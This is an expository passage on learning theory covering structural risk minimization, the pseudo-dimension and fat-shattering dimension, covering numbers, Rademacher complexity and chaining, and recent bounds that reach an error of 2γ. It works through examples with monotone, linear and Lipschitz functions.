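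Convex polygons with at most k corners have VC dimension 2k + 1. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the 1971 inequality gives penalties of 0.083 for triangles, 0.108 for hexagons and 0.179 for polygons with 20 corners. If the best triangle mislabels 16% of the sample, the best hexagon 10% and the best polygon with 20 corners 9%, adding the penalties gives 0.243, 0.208 and 0.269, so SRM selects the hexagon from these three. ERM over all polygons would keep adding corners until it fitted the sample as closely as possible. SRM can stop searching at 28 corners, because from 29 on the penalty alone exceeds 0.208.

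Not knowing the right class in advance raises the penalty very little. For hexagons it rises from 0.107 to 0.108, because the weight adds only ln(1/wₖ), about 2 ln k + 0.5, to a sum of more than 140. But the guarantee is also weaker than before, because the sample size SRM needs to do nearly as well as a given polygon depends on that polygon's number of corners, and no single sample size works for all polygons.

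Sutherland objects that an algorithm which minimizes a bound is only as good as the mathematics behind the bound. If the penalty is too large, SRM selects classes that are too simple. The objection is serious because the constants are so loose. In the example, SRM would select the hexagon over the triangle only if the hexagon lowered the empirical risk by more than 0.025, although a difference of 0.01 on 100,000 examples might well be real. A penalty based on the agnostic bound also misses the faster rate if the problem is realizable. The usual alternative is to train one predictor from each class and compare them on held-out examples. For M predictors, the bound for finite classes applies, with ln M replacing every term that depends on d.

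### Independent examples and a class fixed in advance

The swaps in the proof are valid only if all 2n examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Suppose a file of 100,000 records contains each of 10,000 independent records ten times. The formula gives a gap of 0.095 with n = 100,000, but the correct n is 10,000, which gives a gap of 0.27. A random split into training and test records would not reveal the problem, because most test records would have copies in the training set. Testing on examples from new sources, such as patients, farms or months that contributed nothing to the training set, would reveal it.

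A change in the distribution shows up in the same way, as an error on new examples that is higher than the bound permits. But the bound can miss large changes. If a new supplier raises the error of a mango predictor from 10% to 18%, the increase of 0.08 is still within the 0.095 that the bound allows. Comparing the errors directly is much more sensitive, since by Hoeffding's inequality 10,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate the error of a fixed predictor to within 0.014 with 95% confidence.

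The bound also assumes that the choice of class does not depend on the sample. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 features, picks the nine that look most useful on the sample, and then trains a half-space on those nine. Half-spaces on nine fixed features have VC dimension 10, but a different sample could have led to different features, so the bound must cover the half-spaces for all of the roughly 2.7 × 10²¹ possible choices. A union bound over these choices adds 49 to the logarithm and raises the gap from 0.095 to 0.114.

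That correction is modest, but it requires a list of everything the analyst might have done. Sutherland compares this requirement to a rule on a website where people compete to write the shortest program for a task. By default, entries may not use a programming language created after the contest began. If an analyst tries transformations, drops outliers and changes the class until the result looks good, nobody can write down the list afterwards, and the bound for the final class no longer applies. The usual sign is that the error is low on the sample but much higher on data the analyst has never used.

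## Measuring a real-valued class with the fat-shattering dimension

The VC inequality is useful only when a class produces a limited number of labelings, and real-valued classes rarely do. Suppose each function in a class predicts the same probability c that a mango tastes good, whichever mango it is given. Since c can be any number between 0 and 1, the class produces infinitely many outputs on a single mango, and a union bound over those outputs is infinite. But a constant has the same average on every sample as over the whole distribution, so the largest gap between the two averages is zero.

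A complexity measure for real-valued functions therefore has to ignore some differences between them. The pseudo-dimension depends only on whether outputs lie above or below a threshold. The fat-shattering dimension also ignores small differences.

### The pseudo-dimension

David Pollard introduced the pseudo-dimension. A class of real-valued functions shatters the points x₁, …, x_d with thresholds r₁, …, r_d if, for every way of labeling the points "high" or "low", it contains a function f with f(xᵢ) > rᵢ at every high point and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ at every low point. The same thresholds must work for every labeling, though the function can change. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters for some choice of thresholds.

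For binary functions, the pseudo-dimension is the VC dimension. For constant functions it is 1, because no constant is above the higher of two thresholds and below the lower one. Richard Dudley showed that linear functions of k coordinates have pseudo-dimension k. Kearns and Schapire (1994) use this result in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* to analyze least-squares regression. They also show that when labels are 0 or 1, the squared losses of a class have the same pseudo-dimension as the class.

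A finite pseudo-dimension is enough for uniform convergence in a bounded class, but it is not necessary, because the definition counts differences of any size. In an extreme example from Kearns and Schapire, the class contains every function whose values are all either 0.49 or 0.51. This class shatters every finite set, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite, yet a learner who needs an accuracy of only 0.01 can predict 0.5 everywhere without seeing any data.

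### A gap around each threshold

The fat-shattering dimension requires a gap around each threshold. A class shatters x₁, …, x_d at scale γ if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every pattern of high and low, some function in the class satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at the high points and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at the low points.

The fat-shattering dimension fat_γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters at scale γ. In the last example it is infinite for γ up to 0.01 and zero for any larger γ. Kearns and Schapire introduced the definition to prove a lower bound: learning the class to within γ takes a number of examples at least proportional to fat_γ. (They used strict inequalities, which can change the dimension only at the exact scales where it jumps.)

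Papers differ on what γ stands for. Kearns and Schapire, like most lecture notes, including Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, measure γ from the threshold to the function, so the full gap is 2γ. But Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, and Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, require only γ/2 on each side, so the full gap is γ. Here γ is always the half-width, so fat_γ in a full-gap paper is fat_{γ/2} here. For the linear functions below, overlooking this difference changes the dimension by a factor of four.

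### Monotone functions

A non-decreasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] might describe how the probability that a mango is good rises with its softness. The class of all such functions has infinite pseudo-dimension. Any n points, in increasing order, can be given the thresholds 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., n/(n + 1). A function can then pass slightly above or below each threshold, in any pattern, and still increase from one point to the next.

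At scale γ, the class can shatter only 1/(2γ) points at most. Suppose it shatters x₁ < x₂ < … < x_d with thresholds r₁, …, r_d, and take a function that is high at xᵢ and low at xᵢ₊₁. Its value is at least rᵢ + γ at xᵢ and at most rᵢ₊₁ − γ at xᵢ₊₁. Since the function does not decrease, rᵢ₊₁ must be at least rᵢ + 2γ. The first threshold is at least γ, because a function that is low at x₁ cannot go below 0, and by the same reasoning the last is at most 1 − γ. Fitting d thresholds into this range requires γ + 2γ(d − 1) ≤ 1 − γ, which simplifies to d ≤ 1/(2γ).

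The bound is exact because thresholds rᵢ at γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on achieve it. Each function takes the value rᵢ + γ or rᵢ − γ at the i-th point. The high value at one point equals the low value at the next, so every pattern of high and low values is non-decreasing. Therefore fat_γ is the integer part of 1/(2γ). At γ = 0.1 it is 5, with thresholds 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

### Linear functions

Let the class contain the functions w·x with weight vectors of norm at most B, on inputs of norm at most R. Its fat-shattering dimension is at most (BR/γ)², however many coordinates the inputs have. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2024) uses random signs to prove a version of this bound, and the argument is short for functions without an offset.

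Suppose the class shatters x₁, …, x_d at scale γ. Write a pattern as signs yᵢ, with +1 for high and −1 for low. The first step removes the thresholds. Let w belong to the function for the pattern y, and w′ to the function for the opposite pattern. Then

yᵢ(w·xᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ γ and −yᵢ(w′·xᵢ − rᵢ) ≥ γ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels rᵢ, so the vector v = (w − w′)/2 satisfies yᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≥ γ at every point, and its norm is still at most B.

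Next, add up these inequalities over all d points. The result is

dγ ≤ v·(y₁x₁ + … + y_d x_d) ≤ B‖y₁x₁ + … + y_d x_d‖.

This holds for every pattern, so it is enough to find one in which the signed sum is short. If the signs are chosen by tossing fair coins, the expected squared norm of the sum is ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_d‖² ≤ dR², because the products of different points average to zero. At least one pattern has a squared norm no larger than this average, so its norm is at most R√d. Hence dγ ≤ BR√d, and d ≤ (BR/γ)².

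With B = R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100. A class with a million coordinates reaches this limit because weights of ±0.1 along each of 100 perpendicular unit vectors produce every pattern, and these weight vectors have norm exactly 1. The pseudo-dimension of the same class is a million. The fat-shattering dimension is lower because shattering more than 100 points would require longer weight vectors or a smaller gap.

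Allowing an offset b of any size changes the bound little. In a pattern with equally many high and low points, b cancels from the sum, and averaging over only these patterns gives a bound of (BR/γ)² + 2, or 102 in the example. Attias and Kontorovich average over all patterns and get a bound of about 6.7(BR/γ)².

### Lipschitz functions

A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The class here contains all such functions from the k-dimensional unit cube to [0, 1], where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate.

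Suppose the class shatters two points at scale γ ≤ 1/2. Then some function in the class is at least γ above the higher threshold at one point and at least γ below the lower threshold at the other. Its values at the two points differ by at least 2γ, so the points must be at least 2γ/L apart. Conversely, the class shatters any set of points that are all at least this far apart. To show this, we can set every threshold to 1/2 and assign each point the value 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. Any two assigned values differ by at most 2γ, so they satisfy the Lipschitz condition with constant L, and every such assignment extends to an L-Lipschitz function on the whole cube.

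The dimension is therefore the largest number of points that fit into the cube at least 2γ/L apart. A grid fits the most, with (m + 1)ᵏ points, where m is the integer part of L/(2γ). For L = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is 6 points when k = 1, 36 when k = 2 and about 60 million when k = 10. Smoothness alone does not stop the dimension from growing with the number of input features, whereas a bound on the norm of a linear function does.

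### What the scale buys

The fat-shattering dimension is never larger than the pseudo-dimension, and it never increases as γ grows. As γ shrinks toward zero, it rises to the pseudo-dimension, because shattering d points takes only 2ᵈ functions. We can shift the thresholds slightly until none of these functions has a value equal to the threshold at any of the points. The smallest distance between the functions' values and the thresholds is then positive, and the class shatters the points at that scale.

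If the pseudo-dimension is finite, fat_γ therefore stays below one fixed number at every scale. If it is infinite, fat_γ may be finite at every scale but grow without limit as γ shrinks, as for monotone functions, or it may become infinite below some scale, as for the functions with values 0.49 and 0.51. The table also includes an example from *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997), the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x is between 0 and e⁻ˣ. This interval is wide enough for a gap of 2γ only at the first few integers.

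| Class | Pseudo-dimension | fat_γ | At γ = 0.1 | At γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values between 0 and e⁻ˣ on the positive integers | infinite | integer part of ln(1/(2γ)) | 1 | 3 |
| Monotone, [0, 1] to [0, 1] | infinite | integer part of 1/(2γ) | 5 | 50 |
| Linear, B = R = 1, a million coordinates | 1,000,000 | integer part of 1/γ², up to a million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1-Lipschitz on the ten-dimensional cube | infinite | (m + 1)¹⁰, with m the integer part of 1/(2γ) | 60 million | 10¹⁷ |
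| Values 0.49 and 0.51 only | infinite | infinite up to γ = 0.01, then 0 | 0 | infinite |

The scale lets the measured complexity depend on the accuracy needed. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a meteorologist who forecasts the next day's temperature. Before a Space Shuttle launch the forecast has to be precise, which takes a lot of data. On ordinary days a rougher forecast is enough, and the meteorologist can fit a coarser model with less data.

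The pseudo-dimension is still convenient when it is small. It requires no limit on the weights and does not depend on the units of the output. Switching from meters to centimeters multiplies every output by 100, which changes fat_γ at any fixed γ but leaves the pseudo-dimension the same. For a regression with five weights, the pseudo-dimension of 5 is usually enough.

### One threshold for all points

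A simpler definition uses a single threshold r for all the points. Vapnik proposed this version without a gap, and Alon, Ben-David and colleagues added the scale γ. The resulting dimension is at most fat_γ, since using the same threshold for every point is a special case of choosing one for each.

The common-threshold dimension can be much smaller than the fat-shattering dimension. For monotone functions it is 1 at every scale up to 1/2, because no monotone function is above r at one point and below r at a later one. At γ = 0.1 these functions shatter five points, but only with a different threshold for each.

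For functions with values in [0, 1], though, the two dimensions cannot be arbitrarily far apart. Kleer and Simon (2021), in *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions*, give a short proof. Suppose the class shatters d points at scale γ. All thresholds then lie between γ and 1 − γ. Round each one to the nearest multiple of γ, which moves it by at most γ/2 and so leaves a gap of at least γ/2 on each side. The rounded thresholds take at most ⌈1/γ⌉ − 1 different values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so at least one value is shared by a proportionate number of points. Therefore

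fat_γ ≤ (⌈1/γ⌉ − 1) × (the common-threshold dimension at scale γ/2).

At γ = 0.1 the factor is 9, which gives a bound of 9 for monotone functions, while their true fat-shattering dimension is 5. The proof requires a bounded range. Monotone functions with unbounded values still have a common-threshold dimension of 1, but their fat-shattering dimension is infinite at every scale because the thresholds can rise without limit in steps of 2γ.

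### Maxima, medians and averages

Many predictors combine simpler ones. A random forest averages decision trees, and some boosting methods for regression take a median. If an adversary can replace each input with any of k corrupted versions, the learner must guard against the maximum of k losses. Attias and Kontorovich bound the fat-shattering dimension of such combined classes using the dimensions of their parts.

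Let D be the sum of fat_γ over k classes. For the class of all maxima of k functions, one from each class, and likewise for minima and medians, they prove

fat_γ ≤ 35 D (ln(126 D))².

Their proof turns each function into a partial labeling. A point gets the label 1 if the function's value minus the threshold at that point is at least γ, 0 if it is at most −γ, and a blank in between. The partial labelings from one class shatter at most fat_γ points. In place of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the proof uses a 2022 lemma by Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran. If a partial class shatters at most v points, with v at least 1, one can fill in its blanks on n points so that at most n^(7v log₂ n) complete labelings result.

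If the maximum of the k functions is at least γ, at least one of them has the label 1, and if it is at most −γ, all of them have the label 0. So wherever the label of the maximum is not blank, the maximum of the completed labels equals that label. If the combined class shatters n points, combining completed labelings must produce all 2ⁿ patterns, which requires 2ⁿ ≤ n^(7D log₂ n), or n ≤ 7D(log₂ n)². So n cannot be much larger than D(ln D)².

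The bound is very general, but it can be far larger than the true dimension. For ten classes of monotone functions at γ = 0.1, D is 50 and the bound is about 134,000. The true dimension of the combined class is still 5, because a maximum of monotone functions is itself monotone. Attias and Kontorovich did not try to optimize the constants. It is worth checking whether the combined functions belong to a familiar class before using the general bound.

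The average of several labels is usually not a label, so averages need a different argument. For functions with values between −1 and 1, Attias and Kontorovich bound the dimension by a constant times D′ (ln(k/γ))^(1+s) for any small s > 0, where D′ is the sum of the dimensions at a smaller scale, a constant times sγ. This bound also covers maxima, medians and any other rule whose output changes by no more than the largest change among its inputs. An average of linear functions is linear, so the dimension of the class of such averages stays below (BR/γ)² for any k.

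For maxima of k linear functions with bounded weights, offsets and inputs, the fat-shattering dimension has an upper bound of order k ln(k)(BR/γ)², independent of the number of coordinates. If the weights are unlimited and the inputs have p ≥ 4 coordinates, the dimension is of exact order pk ln k. The dimension of the maximum can therefore exceed the sum of the component dimensions by a factor of order ln k. It is not known whether a factor of this order is enough for all classes, including nonlinear ones.

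A 2019 paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour claimed a bound of 2 ln(3k) × D for maxima, which would have settled that question. The proof wrongly assumed that one can fill in the blanks of a partial class without increasing its VC dimension. Yann Guermeur pointed out the mistake, and the 2022 paper with the lemma above showed that some partial classes of VC dimension 1 have infinite VC dimension however one fills in the blanks. Attias and Kontorovich conjecture that the bound still holds for maxima, but nobody has proved it.

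They found variants of the same mistake in two other papers. One, by Kontorovich, bounded maxima of linear functions by replacing each function with its sign. The signs shatter every set that the functions shatter with a gap around zero, but they can also shatter many other points where there is no gap, and with enough coordinates they always do. An older bound for combined classes may have the same problem if its proof fills in blanks or takes signs in this way.

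### Uniform convergence requires a finite dimension at every scale

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a bounded real-valued class has uniform convergence exactly when fat_γ is finite for every γ > 0, which is the counterpart of the fundamental theorem for binary classes. Monotone, bounded linear and Lipschitz functions all meet this condition, although the monotone and Lipschitz classes have infinite pseudo-dimension.

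One direction uses a version of the memorizing argument. Suppose fat_γ is infinite for some γ, so the class shatters sets of every size at scale γ, and fix any sample size n. By rounding the thresholds as before, but to a much finer grid, we can find arbitrarily many points that share one threshold r and keep almost all of the gap. Take N such points, with N much larger than n, and draw inputs uniformly from them. For any sample, the class contains a function that is about r − γ at every sample point and at least about r + γ at every other point. Its sample average is lower than its true average by nearly 2γ, however large n is. At γ = 0.1, this error is almost 0.2.

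The other direction is harder and requires a bound on covering numbers, which count the representatives needed to approximate the whole class on a sample. The 1997 proof shows that if fat_γ is finite at a single scale γ, the largest gap eventually falls below a constant times γ, where the constant is at most 24. Aiyer and colleagues found the exact constant, which is 2 when γ is measured as a half-width. The largest gap eventually falls below 2γ + ε for every ε > 0 exactly when fat_γ′ is finite for every γ′ > γ. They also deduce that if k classes with values in [0, 1] all have this property at the same γ, so do the classes of their maxima, medians and averages.

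The theorem needs bounded functions. The class of functions cx on the interval from −1 to 1, where c is any real number, has pseudo-dimension 1. But the gap for each function is |c| times the error of the sample mean of x, so it can be arbitrarily large.

If predictions and labels lie in [0, 1], changing a prediction by t changes its squared loss by at most 2t. A class with finite fat_γ at every scale γ therefore has uniform convergence for its squared losses as well as for its predictions, so ERM learns it. For the case where labels are 0 or 1 and the learner has to estimate the probability of a 1, Kearns and Schapire showed that finite fat_γ at every scale is necessary, but left open whether it is sufficient. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues later proved that it is sufficient.

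With real-valued labels, whether learning requires a finite fat-shattering dimension depends on noise. For every set S of positive integers, let f_S be 3/4 on S and 0 elsewhere, plus a constant between 0 and 1/4 whose digits encode S. This class shatters any finite set of positive integers at scale 1/4. Yet if the labels are exact, one example is enough to determine the constant, and therefore S and f_S. Karbasi and Velegkas recount that in regression with exact labels, a finite fat-shattering dimension is sufficient for learning, but the known necessary condition uses a different dimension.

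Noise can make such codes unreadable. *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Bartlett, Long and Williamson, 1994) proves that, under mild conditions on the noise, a class is learnable exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Under slightly different conditions, which Gaussian noise satisfies, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class exactly when fat_γ grows at most polynomially in 1/γ. The growth is polynomial with degree 1 for monotone functions, degree 2 for bounded linear functions, and degree k for Lipschitz functions on a k-dimensional cube. For Lipschitz functions in ten dimensions, halving γ therefore multiplies fat_γ by roughly a thousand.

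## Turning the fat-shattering dimension into an error bound

If fat_γ is finite at every scale, the largest gap between sample averages and true averages shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but finiteness alone does not bound the gap after, say, 10,000 examples. We can get a bound by following the proof of the VC inequality with one change. We choose finitely many lists of function values on the sample so that every other list is close to one of them, and count these lists instead of the sample's labelings.

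The procedure has four steps:

1. Restrict every function to the sample, which turns it into a list of n numbers.
2. Cover these lists with finitely many representatives.
3. Use the number of representatives to bound how well the class can fit random signs.
4. Convert the result into a bound on the gap between sample averages and true averages.

The argument uses the fat-shattering dimension only in the second step, to bound the number of representatives. Below, functions take values between −1 and 1 unless another range is given.

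### Covering numbers

Let V be the set of vectors (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) for all functions f in the class. A cover of V at radius r is a finite set of vectors such that every vector in V lies within r of at least one of them. The vectors in the cover need not come from functions in the class. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest such cover.

The size of a cover depends on how we measure distance. The maximum distance between two functions is their largest difference at any sample point, and the root-mean-square distance is the square root of their average squared difference over the sample. If two functions agree at 9,999 points and differ by 1 at the last, their maximum distance is 1 and their root-mean-square distance is 0.01. The root-mean-square distance is never larger than the maximum distance, so a cover in the maximum distance is also a cover in the root-mean-square distance.

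Covering numbers generalize the count of labelings. If outputs are 0 or 1 and r is below 1/2, no representative can be within r of two different labelings under the maximum distance, so N(r) equals the number of labelings of the sample.

For monotone functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], we can build a cover by dividing the range into five intervals of width 0.2 and rounding each value to the midpoint of its interval, which moves it by at most 0.1. On 100 points in increasing order, a rounded function is a non-decreasing sequence of five levels. There are C(104, 4) such sequences, or about 4.6 million, and the logarithm of this number is about 15. Covering all functions from these points to [0, 1] in the same way takes 5¹⁰⁰ rounded functions, and the logarithm of that number is about 161.

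For a general class, a real-valued version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the covering number. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved the first such lemma in 1997. In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (2023), a 1998 paper reissued with a correction, Bartlett and Long adapted the argument to the average distance between vectors. They round all values to a grid of width 1/b, take a large family of vectors that are far apart, and split it into pairs. The two vectors in each pair differ noticeably at many points. By the pigeonhole principle, many pairs differ at the same point and have the same two values there. The higher members of these pairs form one group and the lower members another. If both groups shatter some set of points, the whole family shatters that set together with the common point, much as in Pajor's proof for binary classes. The number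 of shattered sets therefore at least doubles whenever the family grows by a factor of b³. Each shattered set has at most fat_γ points, and n points have a limited number of subsets that small, so the family cannot be very large.

A separated family that cannot be enlarged is also a cover, because any vector far from all its members could join it.

Aiyer and colleagues worked out how the size of covers in the maximum distance grows with the sample size n. Let γ* be the scale above which fat_γ is finite. Below radius γ*, the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to n, so a union bound is useless. Between γ* and 4γ* it grows at most like (ln n)², and above 4γ* at most like ln n. The 1997 paper had left open whether ln n is always enough. Some classes need almost (ln n)² at radii below 2γ*, but the question is still open between 2γ* and 4γ*.

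### Rademacher complexity

Toss a coin for each sample point to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and look for the function whose values best match them. The Rademacher complexity is the average success of this search:

Rad(V) = E[ max over v in V of (σ₁v₁ + … + σₙvₙ)/n ].

A single function has Rademacher complexity 0 because, on average, its values agree with the random signs as often as they disagree with them. The class of all functions with values ±1 has Rademacher complexity 1 on distinct points because, for any choice of signs, it contains a function that matches them all.

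For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ R, we can bound the Rademacher complexity directly. The best w points in the direction of the signed sum σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, so the maximum is B/n times the length of that sum. The expected squared length is at most nR², by the same calculation that bounded the fat-shattering dimension of this class. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most BR/√n, which is 0.01 when B = R = 1 and n = 10,000.

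To return to true averages, we again use a ghost sample and random swaps. The expected largest excess of a true average over a sample average is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity, because each of the two samples contributes one copy. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far the largest excess strays from its expected value. Replacing one example changes it by at most 2/n, so it exceeds its expected value by t with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). Applying this in both directions gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

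Δ ≤ 2 Rad + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where Rad stands for a bound that holds on every sample. For the linear class with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.020 + 0.027 = 0.047.

### Massart's lemma and Dudley's chaining bound

Few classes allow such a direct calculation. For the rest, we need to get from covering numbers to Rademacher complexity. Massart's lemma does this for a finite set of N vectors whose root-mean-square size is at most s:

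Rad ≤ s √(2 ln N / n).

For one vector, the expected value of exp(λ × signed average) is at most exp(λ²s²/(2n)). The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so the expected maximum is at most (ln N)/λ + λs²/(2n). Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives the lemma. The resulting bound depends on the number of vectors only through its logarithm, as in the union bound, but is proportional to their size.

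For an infinite class, we can apply the lemma to a cover of radius r and add r for the approximation error:

Rad ≤ r + √(2 ln N(r) / n).

This can give a bound much larger than necessary. For monotone functions with values in [0, 1] and 10,000 sample points, subtracting 1/2 from every function does not affect the Rademacher complexity, so we can use s = 1/2. Rounding to 16 levels gives r = 0.031 and ln N(r) ≈ 110, and the bound is 0.031 + 0.074 = 0.105, close to the best that this rounding can achieve. But every monotone function is an average of thresholds, and averaging cannot increase the best match with the signs. Thresholds produce only 10,001 labelings, so Massart's lemma gives a bound of 0.021, a fifth of the bound from rounding.

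The waste comes from treating all the fine representatives as separate vectors of full size, although many of them are close together. Chaining, which removed the logarithm for binary classes, uses covers at radii 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let vᵢ be the representative of v at radius 2⁻ⁱ, and let v₀ = 0. Then v is the sum of the differences vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁ and a small remainder. Both representatives are close to v, so their difference has size at most 3 × 2⁻ⁱ, and there are at most N(2⁻ⁱ)² such differences. By Massart's lemma, step i contributes at most

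6 × 2⁻ⁱ √(ln N(2⁻ⁱ) / n).

Dudley's chaining bound replaces the sum by an integral. In the form that Alon, Hanneke and colleagues quote, it is

Rad ≤ 4α + (10/√n) ∫₀¹ √(ln N(α + t)) dt,

with covering numbers in the root-mean-square distance. Here α is a cutoff that we can choose. The term 4α pays for all detail finer than the cutoff. The integral adds up the square roots of the logarithms over all coarser radii, with dt in the role of the shrinking step size, and 1/√n comes from Massart's lemma.

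### How many examples, and at what accuracy

Suppose we know only that fat_γ is finite at one scale γ. The dimension may still be infinite at slightly smaller scales, which leaves an error of almost 2γ at every sample size. The best we can hope for is therefore an error of 2γ + ε, where more data reduces ε. Binary classes need order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, so the ideal bound would have fat_γ in place of d. No one proved this bound until October 2026.

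| Result | Error it guarantees | Extra logarithmic factors in the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997 | up to 24γ, plus ε | yes |
| Bartlett and Long, 1998 | just above 4γ | log²(1/ε) |
| Colomboni and colleagues, 2023 | an unspecified constant times γ | none |
| Aiyer and colleagues, May 2026 | 2γ + ε | yes |
| Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, October 2026 | 2γ + ε | none |

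The constants in front of γ have a large effect on the bound. According to Bartlett and Long, the 1997 covering bound implies that one can learn to within ε if the dimension is finite at scale ε/192. They replaced 192 by 5, or any other constant above 4. For linear functions with fat_γ = 1/γ², using 5 instead of 192 lowers the dimension in the bound from about 37,000/ε² to 25/ε².

The 2023 correction concerns a different theorem in their paper, about predicting a value by binary search. The original proof took a bound for a threshold fixed in advance and applied it to thresholds that depended on the random test point. Bartlett and Long repaired the proof by querying a fixed grid of thresholds, which also improved the constant. Their bound in terms of fat_γ does not depend on the corrected theorem.

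Better bounds on covering numbers made it possible to remove the logarithms. In 2003 Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin proved that at a radius of a constant times γ, the logarithm of the covering number in the root-mean-square distance is at most of order fat_γ × ln(1/γ) for any sample size. Mark Rudelson and Vershynin extended this work in 2006, including to the maximum distance. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, combined the 2006 results with chaining. The dimension is never larger at coarser scales, so its value at the finest scale bounds it at every scale in the chain. The remaining integral, of √(ln(1/t)) from 0 to 1, is about 0.89, so the logarithm adds only a constant factor. For an error of ε, the resulting sample size is of order (fat_{cε} + log(1/δ))/ε², but the paper does not estimate the constant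 c.

### Reaching the error 2γ

The older proofs lost a factor of 2 because they built covers from separated families. A finite fat_γ limits the size of families whose members are more than about 2γ apart. Used as a cover, such a family has radius 2γ, and going from Rademacher complexity to true averages doubles this to 4γ.

Aiyer and colleagues constructed the cover directly, which allows any radius above γ. Suppose a representative g is within γ + s of a function v at every sample point. They label a point +1 if v − g is at least γ, −1 if it is at most −γ, and leave it blank otherwise. These partial labelings shatter at most fat_γ points, because shattering a set of points requires a gap of γ on both sides of g. The lemma on filling in blanks, which Attias and Kontorovich also used, therefore gives a limited list of complete labelings. They then add s/2 to g where the label is +1 and subtract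 s/2 where it is −1. This reduces the error to at most γ + s/2 at every sample point, since the error at a blank point was below γ and either correction adds at most s/2. For γ = 0.1, starting from g = 0, repeating this step lowers the error bound from 1 to 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and so on, approaching 0.1.

No method can get below γ in general. The class of all functions with values strictly between −γ and γ has fat_γ = 0, but its covering number at any smaller radius grows exponentially with n.

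The number of complete labelings in this construction grows with n, which leaves logarithmic factors in the sample size. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues removed this dependence by allowing each completed labeling to be wrong on a small fraction of the points. These errors add little to the root-mean-square distance because the values are bounded. The proof starts from a learner that can approximately reconstruct a partial labeling from a few of its labeled points. If we choose those points and their labels at random, the probability of reconstructing any given labeling has a lower bound that does not depend on n. A further argument selects a finite list that works for every function. At radius γ + ε, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order fat_γ × ln³(e/ε). It is not known whether ln(e/ε) could replace ln³(e/ε) at this radius.

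Dudley's bound would still be too weak for the result, because its leading term 4α becomes 8γ after doubling. This happens because the covers at successive radii are unrelated. As the radii approach α, two successive representatives of the same function can still be almost 2α apart, so the steps of the chain do not shrink to zero.

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues move each new representative x closer to the previous one, y. If x is more than √(R² − r²) from y, where r < R, they replace x with the point z on the line from y to x at that distance from y. Any vector v within R of y and within r of x is also within r of z. If v lies beyond z, as seen from y, this follows from Pythagoras's theorem, and if v lies on the near side, z is closer to it than x was. With R = 0.101 and r = 0.1, this reduces the bound on the distance between successive representatives from 0.201 to 0.014. They report that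 ChatGPT supplied this lemma.

The new chaining bound is

Rad ≤ α + (32/√n) ∫₀¹ √(ln N(α + t²)) dt.

With α = γ and the new covers, the integral is at most a constant times √fat_γ. Doubling gives the theorem that, for every class with values in [−1, 1] and every γ below 1/2, the largest gap is at most 2γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ once n reaches order (fat_γ + log(1/δ))/ε².

For the matching lower bound, the same paper adds an arbitrary small perturbation to a binary class. Each function has the form

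f(t, x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ b(t),

where h comes from a class of 2ᵈ functions with values ±1 and VC dimension d, and b can be any function from [0, 1] to the open interval (−1, 1). For a fixed h, changing b moves the output by less than 2γ, which is too little to be both high and low at the same point. Different patterns therefore need different functions h, so fat_γ = d. But if t is uniform on [0, 1], some b is close to −1 at every sampled t and close to +1 everywhere else. This adds an error of almost 2γ at any sample size. Since we can choose h and b separately, the error of the binary class comes on top, and reducing that part to ε takes order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

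### Why a single scale can be misleading

The theorem is optimal if we know fat_γ at only one scale, but we usually know more. For linear functions with B = R = 1 and enough coordinates, fat_γ is 1/γ² at every scale, up to rounding. The theorem then gives an error of 2γ plus a constant times 1/(γ√n). A smaller γ lowers the first term but raises the second, so the best γ is of order n^(−1/4), and so is the resulting error. If the constant were 1, the bound at n = 10,000 would be 0.28, whereas the Rademacher calculation gives an expected excess of at most 0.02.

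Chaining over all scales recovers almost all of this difference. At radius 2⁻ⁱ, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order 4ⁱ × i, so step i contributes

2⁻ⁱ √(4ⁱ i / n) = √(i/n)

up to a constant. All steps contribute similar amounts. It takes about ½ log₂ n steps to reach radius 1/√n, where we can stop, and the total is of order (ln n)^(3/2)/√n. Halving the error now takes about four times as many examples, compared with 16 times for the single-scale bound.

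The single-scale bound is so much weaker because it must also hold for classes with arbitrary perturbations just below γ, like the class in the lower bound. Linear functions cannot vary freely at small scales, and the values of fat_γ at those scales reflect this. The same comparison for the other classes, ignoring constants and logarithms, is:
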